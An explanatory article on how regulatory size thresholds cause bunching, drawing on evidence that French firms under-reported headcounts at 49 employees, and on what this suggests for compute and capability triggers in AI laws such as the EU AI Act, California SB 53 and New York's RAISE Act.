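# Bunching below regulatory size thresholds and what it predicts for AI capability triggers

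## What are size thresholds and AI capability triggers?

Many laws apply only to firms or products above a fixed size. A French firm with 49 employees is exempt from duties that begin at 50, such as sharing profits with staff and giving the elected staff committee wider powers. A developer that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model with slightly fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations is normally exempt from the extra duties that the European Union's AI Act imposes above that number. The declared figures alone don't show whether the rule affected either case. The firm may have had no work for a fiftieth employee, or its owner may have turned an applicant away, left a few names off a form, or moved some staff into a second company. The same uncertainty applies to the AI model, whose operation count lawmakers use as a proxy for how dangerous it might be. Do such rules make firms stay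 smaller, or only appear smaller? And what does the experience of ordinary firms suggest about AI developers whose models come close to a limit?

### Basic terms

A threshold is a fixed value of some measured quantity at which legal duties change. The quantity may be a head count, a bank's total assets, the weight of a car or the computation used to train an AI model. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of firms or products just below a threshold. They measure the excess against an estimate of how many would be there if the threshold did not exist. Small firms far outnumber large ones, so a high count of firms with 49 employees is little evidence of bunching unless it exceeds what the counts at surrounding sizes would lead one to expect.

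Bunching can arise in three ways. Real restraint means staying below a threshold by actually being smaller or less capable, as when the French owner does not hire or the AI developer trains a weaker model. Under-reporting means declaring a value below the threshold when the true value is above it, as when the owner employs 53 people and writes 49. Restructuring means splitting, redesigning or timing an activity so that the measured quantity falls below the threshold while the activity continues. For example, if an owner with 60 workers registers two companies of 30, the forms are accurate but the business is as large as before.

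Real restraint, under-reporting and restructuring look the same on a chart of declared sizes, but their consequences differ. Economists who study French firms usually worry about real restraint, because it means jobs and output that are never created. An AI regulator may well welcome it, because a developer that keeps a model less capable reduces the danger the rule addresses. Under-reporting and restructuring leave a capable model in use without the duties the rule imposes.

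### Compute triggers and capability triggers

AI rules use two main kinds of threshold. A compute trigger imposes duties once the computation used to train a model passes a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips carry out. FLOP here is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A capability trigger imposes duties once someone judges that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

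Compute is a practical measure for lawmakers because, according to the same article, a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. But compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities. More training compute lowers a model's error rate fairly smoothly, while its practical abilities improve less predictably, sometimes in jumps. Algorithms also improve, and the article cites estimates that this has the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could stay just under 10^25 FLOP and match a model that would have needed 16 times as much at the start. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with some mechanism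 for updating the number.

A capability trigger is closer to what regulators care about, but capability is harder to measure. Testers have to draw it out of the model with good instructions, tools and repeated attempts, an effort known as elicitation. If they make little effort, a capable model can look harmless.

### The triggers as of December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute trigger, a duty to report models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The main triggers that now apply, or will within weeks, are these:

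| Trigger | Quantity | Who measures it | What the developer must produce | Argument that risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Notice to the AI Office, then evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports | Yes, for developers that follow the EU's code of practice |
| EU AI Act, designation | Capabilities or impact | European Commission | The same duties after designation | As above |
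| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Developer | Short report at release, incident reports | No |
| California SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Developer | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Not under the statute itself |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two tests as California | Developer | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Not under the statute itself |
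| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities that the company defines | Company, sometimes with outside testers | Assessments of capabilities and safeguards | Generally yes, in varying form |

The European rule is formally about capability. Under Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model above the 10^25 figure has those capabilities, and the Commission must amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. A developer may contest the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must then show, from the model's capabilities, that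 the model does not present a systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. French officials have no comparable power over a firm that truly employs 49 people, so a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is less secure than that firm.

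The developer makes the first measurement and must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The Act includes the second condition because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to its preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

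California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A company comes under the law once it has begun a training run and intends to use that much compute.

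SB 53 also sets a second threshold, based on revenue, for frontier developers. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model, with details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the release report and, by default every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. Counting affiliates blocks the simplest way to restructure around the threshold, which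 is to move revenue into a sister firm.

In California, too, the developer does the counting, and the legislature seems to have seen this as a difficulty. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which developers and models the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. The version the legislature first passed covered developers based on their compute costs; National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace that test with the $500 million revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is a little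 stricter than California's in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those fines are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, so they alone give it little reason to stay below the threshold.

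Illinois has gone further, though its law is not yet in effect. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it is the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law generally takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028.

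Federal law could still displace all of this, though as of mid-September 2026 the proposals to do so were still drafts and bills. Six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors had narrowed the part that overrides state law, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The executive branch's measures are voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a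 comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies may choose to give the government access to models before release.

All the compute triggers described here count the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU presumption, the revoked US order nor the United Kingdom's emerging code attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a request.

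### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

California and New York both require large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but neither state sets a capability level that triggers any requirement. The leading companies had their own thresholds before the laws existed, and both legislatures acknowledged this in their findings.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers capabilities such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and speeding up AI research. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a required level of safeguards. A revision in February 2026 put more weight on periodic risk reports, in which the company assesses the overall risk from its models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons,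 cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations.

In each case the company chooses the dangerous capability, runs or commissions the tests and interprets the results. The state laws leave this unchanged, but they give the outcome some legal force because a large developer must comply with its published framework. Under the New York act, it can be penalized for failing to do so. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days, whereas a French employer cannot raise the size threshold from 50 employees to 60.

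### Duties to publish and duties to argue

A developer can satisfy a duty to notify or publish by producing an accurate document, even if the contents are alarming. The EU's two-week notice and the release reports in California and New York are duties of this kind. As either state law is worded, a large developer could publish a summary that describes a serious risk and still release the model, unless its own framework ruled that out. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, but it does not have to show that the risk is low.

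A duty to make a safety argument is more demanding. The developer must explain, with evidence, why the model's risks are acceptable, and it may find that it cannot. The fullest form of such an argument is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms for decades. The writer starts with a main claim, such as that releasing a model will not make a large biological attack materially more likely, and divides it into smaller claims. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or the findings of people who tried to break the safeguards. A reviewer can then see which claims the argument depends on most and which have the least support.

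The easiest safety case for an AI model is that it cannot do the dangerous thing, even when skilled testers try to make it. Once the model can, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards will hold against determined misuse, which takes more work and leaves more room for doubt. A capability trigger lies roughly where the first argument stops working. The developer usually runs the test that determines how much it has to prove.

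Duties of this second kind exist mainly in the EU's code of practice and in companies' own frameworks. The Act sets a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The code's safety and security chapter, a voluntary means of showing compliance, turns this into an explicit duty to argue that a model is safe. Companies that follow the chapter must give the AI Office a report explaining in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "safety case", and since February 2025 it has provided for a governance body to review one before the general release of a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. A September 2025 revision extended this approach to large-scale internal deployments. OpenAI's framework calls for a report on whether the safeguards are sufficient, which an internal advisory group reviews before the company's leadership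 decides.

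## How does a threshold make firms stop short, and how is bunching measured?

An owner who stops at 49 employees avoids the duties that begin at 50, but gives up the profit that more workers would have brought. Stopping makes sense only if the duties would cost more than that lost profit. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) built a model of French firms on this comparison in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. Economists can use the model to predict which firms will stop, and to estimate the cost of the rules from the number that do.

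### The firm's choice

Managers in the model differ in ability, written α. A manager with n workers produces αf(n), where f rises with n, but more and more slowly, because the manager's time and attention are limited. Each worker earns a wage w. The duties apply to firms with more than N workers, and N is 49 for the French rules.

Complying has a fixed cost F, such as managers' time spent on a new committee, and a cost that grows with the payroll, such as a works council budget set as a share of wages. The factor τ stands for the growing part: if τ is 1.01, each worker costs 1% more than the wage. It applies to the whole workforce, including the first 49. The firm's profit is therefore:

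αf(n) − wn, if n ≤ N

αf(n) − τwn − F, if n > N

The total cost jumps at the fiftieth worker, which makes the threshold a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches from kinks, where only the slope of the cost changes, as when a higher tax rate applies only to income above a limit. A person who earns a little more still ends up slightly better off at a kink but can end up worse off at a notch.

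Away from the threshold, a firm hires until the last worker adds as much output as that worker costs. The condition is αf′(n) = w below the threshold and αf′(n) = τw above it. More able managers want larger firms. Managers who want 49 workers or fewer can ignore the rule, and those who want far more accept the duties and their cost. Managers who want somewhat more than 49 workers, but not enough to justify the cost, all stop at exactly 49.

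The marginal firm is the one whose manager is indifferent between stopping and crossing. If that manager has ability α_r, and the firm would have n_r workers after crossing, then:

α_r f(N) − wN = α_r f(n_r) − τwn_r − F

The left side is the profit from stopping at N, and the right side is the profit from crossing. No firm in the model chooses a size between N and n_r, so the predicted size distribution has a spike at 49 followed by a gap.

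A simple case gives a usable formula. Let output be α√n, and let the duties have only a fixed cost, so that τ = 1. A manager who would hire n workers without the rule must have ability α = 2w√n. That firm earns wn at its preferred size and 2w√n√N − wN if it stops at N. The difference is w(√n − √N)², and for the marginal firm it equals F. So:

(√n − √N)² = F/w

With N = 49, √N is 7. If the duties cost as much as one worker's wage, √n is 8 and n is 64, so the rule holds back every firm that would have chosen between 50 and 64 workers, except that the firm at 64 is indifferent. Measured in units of one wage, that firm produces 128 with 64 workers, pays 64 in wages and keeps 64 before the duties. With 49 workers, it produces 112, pays 49 and keeps 63. The 15 extra workers therefore add one wage of profit, which equals the cost of the duties.

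Garicano and colleagues illustrate their model with the same square-root form and both kinds of cost: F/w = 0.07 and τ = 1.01. The formula for the fixed cost in Garicano and colleagues' online appendix then becomes:

F/w = N − 2τn_r(√(N/n_r) − ½)

Substituting N = 49, τ = 1.01 and n_r = 60 gives about 0.07, so the marginal firm has 60 workers. Without the rule, its manager would have hired about 61, because the extra 1% per worker also slightly shrinks firms that cross the threshold. The fixed cost alone would stop only firms that would otherwise have up to 52 workers from crossing. Most of the effect comes from the 1%, which totals 0.6 of one worker's wage in a firm of 60.

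### Why a small cost has a wide effect

The table gives, for several fixed costs, the largest firm that stops at 49. The middle column uses the square-root form, and the last column uses output αn^0.8, the form Garicano and colleagues prefer for their French estimates.

| Fixed cost, in wages of one worker | Largest firm held back, output α√n | Largest firm held back, output αn^0.8 |
|---|---|---|
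| 0.01 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 60 |
| 1 | 64 | 74 |
| 4 | 81 | 105 |

A threshold cost of a quarter of one worker's wage is enough to stop a firm that would otherwise have grown by seven workers. A firm near its best size loses very little by being slightly too small, because the last worker it hires adds barely more than the wage. In the square-root case, a firm whose best size is 50 loses about half a percent of one wage by stopping at 49, while a firm whose best size is 59 loses nearly half a wage by stopping there. The loss grows roughly with the square of the shortfall, so quadrupling the threshold cost only about doubles the range of firms that stop.

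Banks show the same pattern. The formula and estimates in *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) imply that a cost of 0.4% of profits is enough to keep a bank below a size threshold when it would otherwise be nearly 10% larger.

A noticeable pile-up therefore doesn't prove that a rule is expensive. Economists' estimate of the cost also depends on how quickly they assume returns to hiring diminish. Being several workers short does less harm when the exponent is 0.8 than when it is 0.5, so a smaller cost can explain the same gap. For France, lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the estimated per-worker cost from 2.3% to 5.9%.

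### Estimating the excess

To measure bunching, economists need the counterfactual distribution, which nobody can observe while the rule is in force. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out a widely used method with Pakistani tax records. Pakistan's income tax applied a higher rate to a person's entire income once it passed a bracket limit, so a small raise could leave someone with less money. Adapted to firms, the procedure runs as follows:

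1. Sort the firms into narrow bins, for example one bin per employee, and count the firms in each.
2. Set aside a range around the threshold where avoidance has visibly changed the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining counts and extend it across the range set aside. This is the counterfactual distribution.
4. Add up the excess over the curve below the threshold and the shortfall above it.
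5. Divide the excess by the height of the curve to find how far the marginal firm moved, and use the indifference condition to turn that distance into a cost.

Kleven and Waseem knew the tax and used the last step to work out how strongly people respond to it. With labour rules, economists don't know the cost, so they have to make an assumption about production instead.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms at each size from 50 to 64, and there are 1,500 more firms at 49 than it predicts. Those 1,500 firms would have filled all 15 of those sizes, so the marginal firm would have had 64 workers without the threshold. In the square-root case, the duties then cost that firm one worker's wage.

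That calculation assumes that every firm that would gain by responding does so. Many people don't respond, because they are unaware of the rule or cannot easily adjust. Each Pakistani bracket limit had a range of incomes just above it where anyone could have had both more money and more free time by earning less. About 90% of the wage earners who would have been in those ranges stayed there, as did 50–80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem divide the measured excess by the share who do respond, which makes it ten times larger for wage earners. In the example with firms, if only half responded, the excess would be 750. Without a correction, an economist would conclude that the duties cost 0.27 of a wage, about a quarter of the true figure.

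Garicano and colleagues use the whole size distribution instead of a window around the threshold. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which is a straight line when size and number of firms are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A fixed cost produces a bulge below the threshold and a valley above it, after which the distribution returns to the original line. A per-worker cost also lowers the line for all larger firms, by a factor of τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ)), where β is the steepness of the power law and θ is the exponent in the production function. With β = 1.8 and θ = 0.8, roughly the values they use for French manufacturing, a per-worker cost of 1% (τ = 1.01) reduces the number of firms at each size beyond the valley by about 4%.

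Real data are less tidy than the model. The French bulge starts at about 46 workers, and the valley contains some firms. The authors attribute this in their model to errors in measured employment, though they think the cost of changing a workforce quickly also plays a part. When they increased the assumed error (the standard deviation in log size) from 0.15 to 0.5, the effect of the rules became almost impossible to see on a chart. A smooth chart is therefore weak evidence that firms ignore a threshold. Simulations in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) suggest that when frictions spread bunching out, the usual methods may underestimate responses and give too much confidence in the result.

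### Testing for a break and comparing before with after

A density test checks only whether the number of firms changes abruptly at the threshold. The economist Justin McCrary's 2008 test estimates the density, or concentration of observations, just below and just above the threshold, and checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. In an example from *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), the difference was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, too small to count as evidence of a break. The analyst must still choose how far from the threshold to look, a difficulty that *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) describes as common to all tests of this type.

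*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a simpler version, which counts the observations on each side of the threshold and applies a binomial test, as one would to check whether a coin is fair. This can mislead for firm sizes because, even without a rule, a power law with β = 1.8 implies about 20% more firms with 45–49 workers than with 50–54. With enough data, the test would wrongly treat that difference as a break at the threshold.

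When a rule has a clear starting date, analysts can use the size distribution from before that date as the counterfactual. They often compare cumulative distributions, which show the share of firms in the window at or below each size. If firms have begun to bunch, the new curve climbs faster just below the threshold and then flattens. This method doesn't require sorting firms into bins, which helps when there are few firms. Alvero and colleagues compared US banks before and after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which imposed new duties at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. They made the same comparison at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new duties began, to check whether bank sizes had shifted for some other reason.

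Even a before-and-after comparison can miss part of the effect. A firm that stays small this year starts next year from a lower base, so over time the threshold also reduces the number of firms well above it. Suppose that each year 10% of small firms become large and 10% of large firms become small. In the long run, half of all firms will be large. If a rule deters one in five of the firms that would have grown, that share falls to 44%. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) found this pattern in Finland, where a payroll tax rose once a firm's yearly capital depreciation passed €50,500. The threshold cut the number of firms above it by about 18%, and the shortfall extended to firms more than eight times over the limit. Fitting a curve to those larger firms therefore means treating them as unaffected by the rule, although it has already reduced their number.

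### What can mislead

Rounding can bias estimates of bunching because people tend to report round numbers and lawmakers tend to set thresholds at them. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis declared their income in whole thousands, and the tax bracket limits were also round numbers, so some of the bunching would have occurred under any tax system. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring bunching at similar round numbers that were not bracket limits, and by separately analysing the people who did not round. They also allowed for monthly rounding, since 240,000 rupees a year is 20,000 a month. For French firms, the bias would go in the opposite direction. The duties already apply at 50 employees, so rounding up to 50 would hide some of the bunching at 49.

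Small samples are harder to correct. Six of eight firms near a threshold could be below it by chance rather than avoidance, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in eight tosses about one time in seven. Eight firms are also too few to fit a flexible curve, and a before-and-after comparison has little power to detect a change.

Several rules may also start at the same size. French firms reaching 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits and face higher costs for collective dismissals, among other things. Bunching at 49 reflects the combined cost of these rules, and the size distribution alone doesn't show how much each one contributes. Different parts of French law also count employees differently, so a firm can be above the threshold for one duty and below it for another.

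The most serious statistical objection is that the amount of bunching cannot identify the strength of the response unless the analyst restricts the shape of the counterfactual, the distribution that would exist without the threshold. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) proved this in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. In the earlier example, an excess of 1,500 firms could mean 100 firms at each of 15 sizes, which implies a cost of one wage, or 300 at each of five, which implies a cost of only 0.12 of a wage. The width of the gap above a notch could in principle distinguish the two, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that clean gaps do not appear in real data. Song (2024) shows that a precise answer is possible if the counterfactual is analytic, which roughly means that its shape in one stretch determines its shape everywhere else. Weaker assumptions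 give a range of answers.

How much this matters depends on the population. A natural hump just above 50 would be a strange coincidence among hundreds of thousands of firms whose sizes otherwise fall off smoothly, but not among a few dozen unusual firms. The usual precaution, according to the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, is to repeat the estimate with different windows and curves. Even if the estimates agree, there could still be a hump that all the curves miss.

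The guide also notes that the method assumes firms move in only one direction and stay near the threshold. Restructuring can break the second assumption. If a firm of 60 people splits in two, for example, the gap above 50 grows but the excess at 49 does not.

Under-reporting is a more serious problem because it can produce the same spike and gap that the model predicts. But a firm with 64 workers that declares 49 has lost no output. Its owner is weighing the cost of the duties against the risk and penalty of being caught, so the indifference condition does not apply, and an economist who uses the formula anyway will report lost production that never occurred.

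Separating real responses from misreporting requires a second measurement that the person making the declaration does not control, however much the curve is refined. For Pakistani wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared declared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. In France, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt firm sizes from social security records, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

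## Do French firms really stop at 49 employees?

The best-known estimates of what the 50-employee rules cost France use headcounts that employers report on their tax forms. The spike at 49 in those forms disappears in payroll records. If employers keep hiring but report 49, the main losers are their workers, who miss out on a works council and a share of the profits.

### What begins at 50

Askenazy and colleagues describe the main duties as they stood between 2000 and 2015:

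| Duty | What it involves | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Works council | Elected staff members with 20 paid hours a month each, a budget of 0.2% of payroll and a right to information before steps such as mass redundancies | After 12 months at 50 or more within three years |
| Health and safety committee | The employer, a safety officer, a doctor and two staff members | After 12 months at 50 or more within three years |
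| Profit-sharing | A yearly payment to staff from profits above a 5% return on equity | After six months at 50 or more in a financial year |
| Redundancy plan | Measures to limit job losses when a firm dismisses 10 or more people within 30 days | Immediately |

Unions also gained more freedom to choose their representative in the firm. Firms with more than 50 employees needed an outside auditor if their sales or balance sheet were large enough. After 2017, works councils became part of a single staff committee.

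The labour code uses full-time equivalents to determine whether a firm must set up a works council or share its profits. Two half-time workers count as one, agency workers generally count for the time they are present, and apprentices do not count. On the tax form, firms report a different number, the average of their headcounts at the end of each quarter, which has no legal effect on either obligation.

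Profit-sharing can be expensive for the owner. The legal minimum is half the profit above 5% of equity, multiplied by the share of wages in value added. A firm with €1 million in equity, €200,000 in profit and wages equal to half its value added would owe its staff €37,500.

Firms that declared 40–49 employees made about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for those that declared 50 or more. For a firm of 50, the difference is €55,000 a year. Askenazy and colleagues attribute most of it to the works council and profit-sharing, but their calculation seems to contain a tenfold error. They put the council's budget at about €29,000, but 0.2% of the payroll for 50 people earning roughly €29,000 each is €2,900. With the smaller figure, the two duties account for about €30,000 of the difference.

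### Estimates based on declared size

Garicano and colleagues used tax records on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. That figure is for manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 workers in 2000, and estimates for other years were similar. The estimates varied more between industries, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

The estimated fixed cost was negative, at about −0.94 of one worker's annual wage. The paper suggests that the reporting duties may push firms to keep better records, which saves them some money. Together, the two estimates imply that a firm with 50 workers would bear a cost of about 0.2 of a worker's annual wage, and a firm with 500 about 10.6 times that wage. The national cost therefore depends heavily on firms far above the threshold.

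Garicano and colleagues estimate that national cost at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Almost all of the 1.3% is the cost of compliance, while having workers in the wrong firms lowers output by only 0.02% of GDP. They count compliance costs as waste, so the 1.3% is too high if workers or the public value what the duties provide. They doubt that workers do. If staff accepted lower pay in return for the benefits, wages might fall at the threshold, but they don't.

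The 3.4% figure is higher because the model also includes unemployment. When wages cannot fall far enough to offset the rules, firms hire fewer people. Wage stickiness is set so that the model matches the 2.6-point gap between French and US structural unemployment, the part that remains when the economy is running normally. In effect, this calibration attributes the whole gap to the combination of sticky wages and the 50-employee rules. Two other methods, based on the minimum wage and a finance ministry model, gave similar values for wage stickiness.

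Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, reached a much lower estimate from the same kind of spike. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost when it first reaches 50 employees and a payroll tax while it stays above the threshold. They estimated the one-off cost at about a year's average salary and the tax at only 0.04%. Removing the rules would raise output per worker by just under 0.3%, or by about a tenth of that if new firms can easily enter the market.

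Gourio and Roys fitted their model to the break at 50, whereas Garicano and colleagues' 2.3% comes largely from the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50. Garicano and colleagues object that a one-off cost cannot be the main explanation, because firms that have already had 50 employees also cluster at 49 in the tax data. If the cost were one-off, those firms should have no reason to avoid the threshold again.

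The rules may also slow innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, matches French firms to their patents. The share of firms that innovate generally rises with size but dips just below 50 employees. Firms usually patented more when demand grew in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and that the harm is equivalent to losing at least 2.2% of consumption. Only incremental patents were affected. A firm with a major invention expects to grow well past 50 employees anyway, so the threshold matters less to it.

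Aghion and colleagues sort firms by declared size in both tests. If firms that under-report their size also patent less, the dip could partly reflect which firms declare 49 employees.

### What the payroll records show

Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille*, had already noticed that the size of the drop between 49 and 50 employees depends on the data source. They counted 2.4 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50 in the tax data, but only 1.2 times as many in the payroll data. They thought under-reporting might explain part of the difference, but could not see why an employer would under-report, since the headcount does not affect the tax bill.

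The two sources also measured size differently, so the mismatch between them might not have come from misreporting. Askenazy and colleagues tested this by using the start and end dates of each job to calculate the headcount every employer should have reported on the tax form. The recalculated headcounts have no visible spike at 49.

Employers were careless in general. Only 10–20% declared exactly the right number of workers, and about half declared too few even when they employed far fewer than 50. Close to the threshold, the share declaring too few rose to about 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are the best evidence of deliberate under-reporting, because carelessness should not increase near the threshold.

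The size of the errors also suggests that firms misreported on purpose. The share of firms declaring exactly one employee too few jumped among those that really had 50. The share declaring exactly two too few jumped among those with 51, and so on. Each of these errors brought the declared number to 49. Askenazy and colleagues still found this pattern among firms more than 20 workers over the threshold.

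If many firms really had 49 workers and random errors in the payroll data scattered their counts to either side, there would appear to be an excess of firms at both 48 and 50. Askenazy and colleagues found an excess at 50 but none at 48, so random error is a poor explanation.

Under-reporting can also make growing firms look as if they have stopped at 49 employees. In Garicano and colleagues' tax data, 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. But many owners had apparently kept hiring and reported the same number again. When Askenazy and colleagues measured growth with payroll data, firms that declared 49 employees grew as much as those that declared 50 or more.

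Garicano and colleagues also found that investment per worker rose sharply around the threshold, which they took as a sign that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Firms understating their headcount could also produce this rise. If a firm with 55 workers declares 49, its investment per declared worker is 12% too high.

Whether a firm complied depended on how many employees it declared. Among single-site firms, the share with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50. The share barely rose when full-time-equivalent size, the legal measure, reached 50. More than half of firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not filed the required report on a works council election. Profit-sharing likewise became more common at 50 declared employees but not at 50 full-time equivalents.

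### Why false declarations went unpunished

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that many employers would lie about their headcount. They pointed to heavy fines, possible prison sentences and the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with at least ten workers. An employer who hid a worker from the social security system did face serious risks, but one who registered and paid all 55 workers and then wrote 49 on the tax form faced almost none.

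The tax office generally did not use the headcount to calculate tax, so it had little reason to check the figure, and firms were not fined for reporting a false number. Labour inspectors could have compared the form with payroll records, but they spent most of their time on undeclared work, safety and minimum pay. Askenazy and colleagues went through thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports and found no sign that it verified firm size. Insee, the national statistics office, knew the numbers were poor and from 2008 replaced them with payroll figures where it could.

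*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) suggests that employers had a reason to falsify this number, even though it had no legal effect, because it was public. Firms filed the same accounts with the commercial courts, and free websites used them to show each firm's size bracket. A union looking for firms that should have a works council would therefore pass over any firm listed as "20–49".

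Workers could not easily correct a firm's reported size, because calculating the legal size required everyone's contract hours, which even staff representatives could not see. Only an auditor appointed by the works council was entitled to all the information, and firms that under-reported had usually avoided setting up a works council. Unions already present in a firm gained access to some payroll data after a court ruling in 2016. AI regulators face a similar difficulty when a developer measures its own model.

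One dispute over profit-sharing for 2005 reached France's highest civil court. The firm's auditor calculated that the firm had 49.98 workers in November 2004 and 49.67 in January 2005, while the works council's auditor calculated 50.31 and 50.00. The court accepted the council's figures, but not until 2017.

### How the earlier authors replied

In the online appendix to their innovation paper, Aghion and colleagues respond to the under-reporting study by arguing that the payroll data are also flawed. Up to 18% of the hours are estimates, agency workers are missing before 2018, and 35-hour contracts look the same as 39-hour ones. They think these flaws could hide a real break at 50.

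This is a reasonable criticism of the full-time-equivalent measure, but Askenazy and colleagues also rebuilt the simple headcount, which does not depend on hours, and found no spike there either. Some break may still exist, since Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier's payroll ratio of 1.2 is higher than the roughly 1.04 that a smooth power law would imply, though far below the 2.4 in the tax data.

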